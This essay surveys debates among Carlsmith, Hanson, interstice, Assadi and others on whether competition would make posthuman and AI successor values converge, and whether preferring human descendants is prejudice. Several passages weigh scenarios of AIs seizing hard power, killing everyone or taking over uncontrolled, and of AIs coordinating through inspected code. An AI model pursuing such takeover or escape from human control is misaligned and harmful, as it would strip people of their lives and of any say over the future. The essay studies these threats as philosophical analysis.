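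Carlsmith concedes that this is a little unfair, since he can pick the most awkward of all possible opponents. Real competition may never produce it. But he also suggests that such an opponent could emerge gradually. An agent that begins to enjoy gathering resources for its own sake may gather slightly more of them, and its successors may go slightly further.

Other disadvantages are more familiar. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that requires either. One that cares about suffering may reject an efficient way of working because the workers would suffer. An agent with frail humans to protect has to use resources for shelter and defence that a rival can use for expansion. And an agent that wants its successors to share its values has to work to make sure they do, while an indifferent rival can skip that work.

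Posthumans with ordinary bodies would carry most of these burdens. They would have children to look after, and probably the moral scruples that humans evolved or learned. AI successors would carry these burdens too, if their makers had managed to make them care about people. Where strategy-stealing fails in these ways, selection works against much of what people hope to pass on, whether by descent or by training.

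Posthumans could avoid part of this disadvantage by employing AIs. Carlsmith compares this to a parent who hires a guard to protect her children. The guard does the work, guided by the parent's values. She can then compete on behalf of those values even if she would be useless in a fight, but only if loyal guards cost about as much as disloyal ones.

### Successors that need not be faithful

interstice thinks competition could keep acting on values indefinitely, because ensuring that successors are loyal slows an agent down. Anyone who makes a successor more capable than herself must either spend time checking that it shares her values or risk that it doesn't. Agents who would be happy to see almost any successor of theirs prosper can skip the check and expand faster.

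Suppose a careful agent and a careless one each start a lineage. In every round, each member of the careful lineage leaves two successors, and 99.9 per cent of these keep their predecessor's values. Each member of the careless lineage leaves three successors, but only 60 per cent keep their predecessor's values. After ten rounds, about 1,014 of the careful lineage's 1,024 members still hold the founder's values, compared with about 357 of the careless lineage's 59,049.

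A founder who wanted her values to last should therefore have been careful. But the descendants of a founder who didn't mind her values changing will control most of the future, and those whose values have changed give selection plenty of variety to act on. A strategy-stealer can't copy this second founder, because it would then lose the values it was trying to protect.

The advantage depends on how unreliable the careless method is. If 90 per cent of the careless successors had kept the founder's values, about 20,600 of them would still hold those values after ten rounds. Even a founder who cared a great deal about her values should then have skipped the checks. But lineages that copy themselves too loosely soon stop being the same lineage. interstice concludes that competition favours a moderate degree of faithfulness, which varies with circumstances. He guesses it is lower at frontiers,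 where there is plenty of unclaimed territory to seize and new conditions make successors harder to check.

Countries that sent out colonies often lost control of them, and some of those colonies became very influential. interstice also points out that today's most powerful societies aren't those that work hardest to control what their members think. This is suggestive, but human rulers have never had a reliable way to check anybody's values. If checking took almost no effort, most of the advantage of neglecting it would disappear.

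### Exact copying

AIs might be able to keep their values easily, at least as long as they don't redesign themselves. Assadi lists several advantages they would have over people. They don't have to age or die, and they can duplicate themselves, correct errors in their own files, and restore an earlier version if their goals drift.

Error correction can remove almost all random changes to a stored mind with only a few copies. Suppose a mind fills a file of ten trillion bits, and each year one bit in a million flips at random in each copy. Its owners compare their copies every year and set each bit to the majority value. An error then survives only if more than half of the copies of a bit flip in the same year. With three copies, about 30 errors survive each year. With five, one survives every 10,000 years, and with seven, one in nearly three billion years.

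Emulations can do all this too, since an emulation is also a file. But human minds change with experience, so an emulation who has run for a thousand years may have changed her mind about most things without a single copying error. Her owners could prevent this by restoring her every evening, but she would lose her memory of each day. It might be better to keep the original in storage and wake it occasionally to judge whether its successors have gone astray. An AI that kept learning would face the same difficulty, so the important difference here is between minds that stay fixed and minds that learn.

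Posthumans with ordinary bodies can't copy themselves exactly, but Assadi suggests they might extend their lives indefinitely, so that leaders never have to hand over power to a younger generation with other ideas. They could also have AIs preserve their values for them.

Copying a mind exactly doesn't help a lineage that has to keep improving its minds to survive. interstice argues that engineers could leave the part of a mind labelled "goals" untouched, redesign everything around it, and find that the new mind wanted something different. Exact copying therefore protects values best when nobody needs a better mind to compete, which would usually mean that competition had already ended.

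### What could end competition

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, and over thousands of years they took most of it. He thinks a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future.

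A world government could ban practices that competition would otherwise favour. Countries might form such a government voluntarily, or a single country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15. Assadi points out that a similar acceleration might raise the share of a country that already has 15 per cent, as China and the United States roughly do, to something like 95.

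Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots, moved one spot over each day and policed the system themselves. AIs might do even better if they could read one another's code, or build machines together to enforce their treaties. Assadi isn't convinced that they could trust the code. The winner of a 2015 contest wrote an innocent-looking program for inspecting nuclear disarmament that could mistake an object containing very little fissile material for a warhead.

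If defence is easy enough, a lineage can ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders went on hunting and gathering while farmers spread across the continents, because farmers couldn't reach them for a long time. Space may one day offer similar protection, since its expansion will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. We don't know whether defenders would have the advantage before then. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that they would, but he doesn't share their confidence.

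If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these protections, its probability has a lower limit:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gave each of these failures a 50 per cent chance must accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To get that minimum below 1 per cent, she would have to give each failure a chance of about 21 per cent or less. Assadi doesn't recommend any particular numbers. The formula assumes that neither extinction nor a takeover by uncontrolled AI comes first. A world government could still fail to use its power to choose.

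Each of these protections would affect posthumans and AIs in a different way. A world government could impose one lineage's values everywhere, so the other's might disappear without the two converging. Coordination would preserve the values of whoever was strong enough to be worth bargaining with. A strong defensive advantage would leave posthumans and AIs side by side, each with their own values, so it would preserve the difference between them most fully.

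Any of these endings could be temporary. A world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have delayed competition for only a small part of the time life on Earth has left. interstice adds that the parts of a singleton may compete with one another. As Hanson warned, expanding aliens could also restart competition from outside.

### Ending competition early or late

The timing of lock-in matters because inherited differences fade over time. If selection pulled both lineages towards the same value, halving the gap between them every 1,000 years, lock-in after a century would preserve about 93 per cent of the original gap, while lock-in after 10,000 years would preserve about 0.1 per cent.

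If competition ends late, it may already have changed what agents value. Assadi notes that agents who then gain control of their future will choose according to the changed values. They may be content with the result, and the people who would have chosen differently at the start will no longer be there to object.

Selection on human values seems weak at the moment. Hanson spent decades predicting what it would produce and now worries about its absence. There used to be many separate cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed those that worked badly. Now there are fewer, wealth and peace keep badly adapted ones going, and norms change faster than their results appear. He calls this cultural drift and takes falling birth rates as its clearest symptom. He expects drift only to delay selection, and to end when groups that have many children and resist outside influence, such as the Amish,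 replace the rest.

Boudry and Friederich think selection will keep weakening. Humans have taken deliberate control of their livestock, their technology and, to some extent, their own reproduction, and more intelligent beings should do this even better. They ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to a blind process.

An AI that can redesign itself at will might still be unable to escape selection, because it can't redesign its rivals. Early farmers planned their harvests carefully, but farming displaced hunting and gathering without any of them planning it. More intelligence gives each agent more control over itself, but no one controls the population's overall direction unless something like Assadi's conditions holds.

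Assadi also gives reasons to expect stronger selection later. Income per person can't grow for ever on limited resources, and if populations keep growing after it stops, people may again live close to subsistence, with little to spare for anything that doesn't help them survive. Rapid technological change may also be hiding selection now, because an institution that suits one level of technology has little time to spread before the next level arrives. If technology levelled off, the best-adapted institutions would have time to take over.

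AIs could go through generations much faster than people. Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, which would fit millions or billions of generations into a human lifetime. At a thousand an hour, there would be about 700 million in 80 years. But selection can act only as fast as success and failure become apparent. If a firm needs a year to find out whether its AI makes money, market selection can act on that AI only 80 times in those 80 years, however often the AI rewrites itself. The remaining changes would come from the AI's own plans or from drift.

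Selection would be much faster where results come quickly, as in automated trading or cyberattacks, and traits that help there could spread within days. Traits whose effects take decades to appear, such as keeping a promise for fifty years, would face hardly any selection before the technology changed again. If AIs also speed up research, the conditions they are adapting to will change faster too. The years of fastest progress might then change AI behaviour in fast markets a lot but bring AI and posthuman values only a little closer together. A government or alliance that ended competition during those years would then lock in most of the original difference between them.

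## What convergence would imply for preferring one successor to another

If competition lasts long enough to erase the differences between posthumans and AIs, it might seem not to matter which of them takes over. The argument runs:

1. Posthuman and AI lineages will end up with the same values.
2. Only the values that a lineage ends up with matter.
3. So there is no reason to prefer posthuman descendants to AI successors.

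Someone who accepts all this may still care a great deal how the future turns out, but she thinks the choice of lineage won't affect it.

### Whether preferring posthumans is prejudice

Hanson reaches much the same conclusion without assuming full convergence. He expects AIs to start out fairly similar to us and our human descendants to end up very different from us, so he sees little reason to fear one more than the other. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the extra fear of AIs partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, heightened by how little we know about what future AIs will be like.

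As Carlsmith reconstructs the charge, people who worry about AI think that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. The charge is that both beliefs are false, so their greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary preference for their own group.

Whether fear of AIs is prejudice depends almost entirely on whether those beliefs are false. Carlsmith points out that if Bob enjoys murder and you don't, keeping your babies away from him isn't bigotry. Campaigns against prejudice usually point to something both groups share, such as being persons or being able to suffer. They don't claim that differences never matter, since that would make owning a laptop as wrong as owning a slave. We can't tell whether fear of AIs is prejudice until we know what AIs will be like, so accusing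 people of prejudice can't settle what AIs will be like.

Hanson also makes an argument about loyalty. In Lantz's paraphrase, it makes evolutionary sense to favour a group if helping it spreads your genes or memes. Favouring your family does this, but favouring your own generation over later ones doesn't. Neither does favouring people on Earth over settlers in space, since the settlers could carry your genes and memes too. Hanson says the same of favouring biological minds over artificial ones, since AIs can carry your memes. If you prefer Star Trek to Star Wars, for example, some AIs will agree and can argue for it in places you will never reach. He expects creatures loyal to their lineage to outcompete those loyal to their present form.

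Aaronson replied that evolution doesn't determine which loyalties he should have. That seems right, even if Hanson correctly predicted which loyalties will spread. Nursing a childless aunt through her last illness does very little to spread anyone's genes, but few people would conclude that they should abandon her.

Aaronson also distinguished between wanting your group to dominate and wanting it to survive, and thought far more people would accept the second. A person could want humans to survive and still be happy for AIs to have most of the galaxy.

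Mowshowitz admits that he demands more similarity from AIs than from his descendants, and thinks he is right to. But he adds that he would be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him in the way he expects AIs to. This suggests that ancestry matters to him largely because he thinks it predicts what a mind will be like.

### What happens before the lineages converge

The second premise leaves out what happens before the values converge. Suppose a posthuman world would at first be better than an AI one, and the gap halves every 1,000 years. Over the whole future, the total difference equals the full initial gap lasting 1,000/ln 2, or about 1,443 years. That is a tiny part of a civilization that lasts a billion years, but if ten billion people are alive at any time, it amounts to about 14 trillion years of life.

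Posthumans would also need to use those years better than AIs would. Mowshowitz expects they would, since he would accept the values of most past human civilizations, including ancient China. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson asked whether this meant that most random futures should have positive value because most random pasts did. Mowshowitz replied only that he was relying on human biology. Hanson then asked whether most people would be repelled, at least initially, by the world of a billion years from now. Mowshowitz agreed, and said they would rather have had the wealth with values closer to their own.

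We can learn something from past civilizations about the early posthuman period, when people would still have human brains. We can learn much less about heavily edited emulations, since the people in even the strangest ancient society were all born human.

#### Killing the people who are alive now

Carlsmith separates the question of whether AIs would kill everyone from whether the future would be any good. Convergence bears only on the second. Two histories could lead to identical civilizations in a million years, even if AIs kill all eight billion people at the start of one and those people die of old age in the other. If only the values a civilization ends up with matter, neither history is better, which hardly anybody would accept.

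This is a reason to want a peaceful handover, whoever takes over. An army of emulations could also kill everyone, and their human origins would be little comfort to the victims.

Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AIs share our values and too little about whether they will obey the law. He says that someone moving abroad asks whether the country has a stable legal system and respects property. Aaronson replied that a Jewish person thinking of moving to Europe in the 1930s might have found the laws acceptable, but would have been wise to look at the culture too. Carlsmith doubts that legal and social incentives would go on protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power. Aaronson's example supports this doubt, because in Germany the people who took power changed the laws.

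One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it was a mistake to assume that AIs would act as a bloc. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common apart from being clever. Another commenter agreed that a takeover would be less likely if many AIs were reliably aligned with humans. He thought that without such alignment, the other outcomes might look much the same to us even if AIs never united, just as people can lose everything in a war between two armies that have no interest in them.

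#### The speed of the change

Aaronson cares most about the speed of change. He thinks people can accept each generation changing by 1 per cent, even though these changes eventually produce a very different world. At that rate, about half of the original would be left after 69 generations, or roughly 2,000 years. An abrupt takeover worries him much more, partly because people would have little chance to influence whatever was replacing them.

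Hanson replied that AI will also change continuously, with each version only slightly different from the last. But AI versions could follow one another much faster than human generations. If a new version appeared every month, 69 of them would take less than six years, and most people who remembered the original would still be alive and might miss it.

### When a small remaining difference matters

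Competition might make the two lineages' values very similar but not identical. Whether that is good enough depends on value fragility, a claim that goes back to Yudkowsky. The claim is that if a very powerful agent pursues values slightly different from yours as hard as it can, you should expect the result to be nearly worthless to you.

On this view, pursuing one aim often serves another only while an agent's options are limited. A restaurant owner who cares only about profit will usually serve decent food, but he would stop if he could make people pay without feeding them.

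The size of the loss depends on how the successors' values still differ. Suppose a civilization has 100 units of resources to split between keeping its minds conscious and giving them interesting lives. Posthumans score the result by multiplying the two amounts and taking the square root, so they would spend 50 on each and score 50. The table shows how posthumans would score the choices of AIs with different priorities.

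| What the AIs care about | Spent on consciousness | Spent on interesting lives | Share of the best posthuman score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Consciousness 40%, interest 60% | 40 | 60 | 98% |
| Consciousness 1%, interest 99% | 1 | 99 | 20% |
| Interest only | 0 | 100 | 0% |

By the posthumans' standards, a moderate difference in emphasis loses almost no value here, but leaving out consciousness loses all of it, because they think an interesting life is worthless if nobody experiences it. If they added the amounts of the two goods instead, every row would score 100 per cent. Value fragility therefore requires a difference in something that other goods can't replace.

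It also requires the AIs to push hard. If AIs that cared only about interest took over an evenly split world and moved just 10 units, the posthumans would lose 2 per cent. Carlsmith thinks something like a hard push is necessary when two sets of values are fairly close. When they are far apart, even a mild effort is enough, since an unambitious agent that wants paperclips still has no reason to make anybody happy.

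An agent might not push so hard if a few planets gave it 99 per cent of what it wanted. Many people also hope that outcomes would be less extreme if power were divided among many agents. Carlsmith has looked for a good argument for this and hasn't found one. The agents could divide up the universe, so that one filled its share with paperclips and the next with staples.

If value fragility is true, rough convergence would not be enough to justify indifference between successors. But fragility doesn't give us a clear reason to prefer posthumans either. Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies to people, whose values also differ slightly. A human neighbour with unlimited power might create a world that you thought was nearly worthless.

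Fragility should matter most if competition stops. While it continues, agents have to spend much of what they have on keeping up with rivals rather than on their own tastes. Once it stops, a small difference in values that didn't affect survival could determine what happens to whole galaxies.

### Convergence on something worthless

Even if both premises are true, the outcome could be terrible. If posthumans and AIs both become agents that want only to grow, there is no reason to prefer one to the other, because both futures are equally bad.

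Even such a world might not be completely worthless. Carlsmith observes that these agents would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. They would also be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious, but nobody knows whether this is true. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. He is more doubtful that they would be kind, because agents that gain from cooperating with their equals may gain nothing from being nice to the weak.

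Assadi mentions a bleaker possibility, suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete. He also points out that a future that falls drastically short of what was possible would be a catastrophe, even if it weren't worthless. Competition has so far produced a world with many good things in it, but he sees no reason to assume that whatever helps an agent win is always good.

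Hanson prefers some outcomes to others. When Mowshowitz asked him how bad things would have to be before he wished nobody had built AI, he said he would have to prefer that humanity live for some more years and then go extinct. He would be disappointed by a vast, uniform universe and hopes for one with many complicated, interacting parts. Carlsmith wonders whether a diverse ecosystem of office supplies would be much better than paperclips.

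#### The ancient Greeks

Carlsmith thinks that if human values would drift until they were worthless to us even without AI, we should exert more control over the future, including over our human descendants. Hanson's comparison removes a reason for singling out AIs, but it does so by giving us reason to worry about our human descendants too.

Hanson asks, aren't we glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them? Carlsmith answers that almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created a civilization devoted to maximising suffering, its members would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks the better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

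Hanson can't use this defence of change, because he says that reasoning has had little to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected. Following their example would then mean accepting descendants who would horrify us in the same way. Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks would be less horrified than Hanson thinks. That would make the historical record more reassuring, but it would weaken Hanson's case that human values drift without limit.

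Carlsmith argues that influencing future people's values doesn't have to be brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants to make paperclips. If you divert it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't done anything to Sally's mind, because she never existed. He still finds something uncomfortable about choosing like this, and he grants that the example doesn't fit present AI training very well, since developers alter a system that already exists.

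#### A guess of 10 per cent

interstice has put a number on an outcome between these extremes. He guesses that a future controlled by AIs that had gone on competing and diversifying would be worth about 10 per cent as much, on average, as one in which humans stayed in control.

He bases the guess on an analogy between AIs and an unknown alien species. He thinks that if AIs keep competing and their values keep changing, a process rather like the one that produced humans will shape them, and they won't reshape the universe around whatever fixed goal their makers gave them. He wouldn't be happy to see such a species replace humanity, but he would prefer it to paperclips. He doesn't calculate the 10 per cent from anything, and a reader who thought that evolution usually produces friendship, or usually produces parasites, could reasonably choose a very different number.

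The guess also implies that origins matter, since full convergence would make the two futures equally good. It fits better with interstice's view that competition can lead to several stable outcomes, which would let some of humanity's legacy survive. But if humans could stay in control only by suppressing competition, the tenfold difference might be due more to control than to ancestry.

Even on his figures, it is worth trying to improve an AI-run future as well as to prevent one. If AIs have a 50 per cent chance of taking over, reducing that chance by 1 percentage point raises the expected value of the future by 0.9 per cent of the value of a human-run future. Improving the AI-run future from 10 to 12 per cent of the value of a human-run one raises it by 1 per cent.

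### Limiting competition or accepting drift

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of restraint on competition, at least to keep out agents that want only to grow. This conclusion makes him uncomfortable because it could mean forbidding certain kinds of mind, or limiting reproduction and the settlement of space. He compares such restraint to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

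Hanson would rather have expansion and very weird descendants than limits on what descendants can become. Lantz paraphrases him as worrying that people will foresee how strange their descendants might become and agree to prevent it, leaving a civilization that never goes beyond the solar system and slowly decays. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, and that we have perhaps a tenth of the energy we could have had as a result. He expects that nobody will be able to coordinate the whole civilization once colonists leave for other stars.

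Katja Grace suggested delaying to get more control over future values. Hanson doubted that a delay would make much difference in the long run. He said that if the computer industry had stopped in 1960 to think for 20 years about what computers should be like, it probably wouldn't have come up with much, because people learn about most things by doing them. Grace pointed out that the engineers of 1960 did build the computers they wanted at the time. Hanson's analogy also assumes that people can correct their mistakes afterwards, which they usually could with a computer in 1960.

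Weakening competition wouldn't preserve our values by itself. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge (2025) argues that creatures with slack, meaning room to depart from what helps them survive, mostly drift at random into strange forms that we wouldn't value either. This objection applies more strongly to leaving successors alone than to steering them.

It is also unclear whether anyone could do the steering. Assadi measures the problem's tractability by how much the best reasonable effort would reduce its probability. For example, a great effort might lower the chance of competition eroding what we value by 1 percentage point, from 40 per cent to 39. He suspects that the real reduction would be small compared with what people could achieve against more immediate risks. If we expect competition to shape the future because leaders have never had much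 control over history, we should also doubt that leaders can stop it.

A world government might prevent the erosion but then become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable because its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi thinks agreements among separate powers may be more promising.

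The choice between control and unrestrained competition depends heavily on how bad a tyranny would be. Suppose that a well-governed future is worth 100 and unrestrained competition leads to one worth 10. If control that goes wrong produces a tyranny worth 0, control is the better choice as long as it has more than a 10 per cent chance of going well. If the tyranny is worth −100, control needs more than a 55 per cent chance.

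interstice would accept that competition may continue and concentrate on what enters it. He wants people to create AIs whose flourishing they would welcome for its own sake, and to slow down the deployment of other AIs while they work out how. Emulations would qualify, but he doubts that they will arrive in time. He suggests copying the brain's way of forming values instead, if it turns out to be simple enough. He suspects that most mammals would build a civilization worth having if somebody made them intelligent enough, so an AI might not need to be very human to be a good successor.
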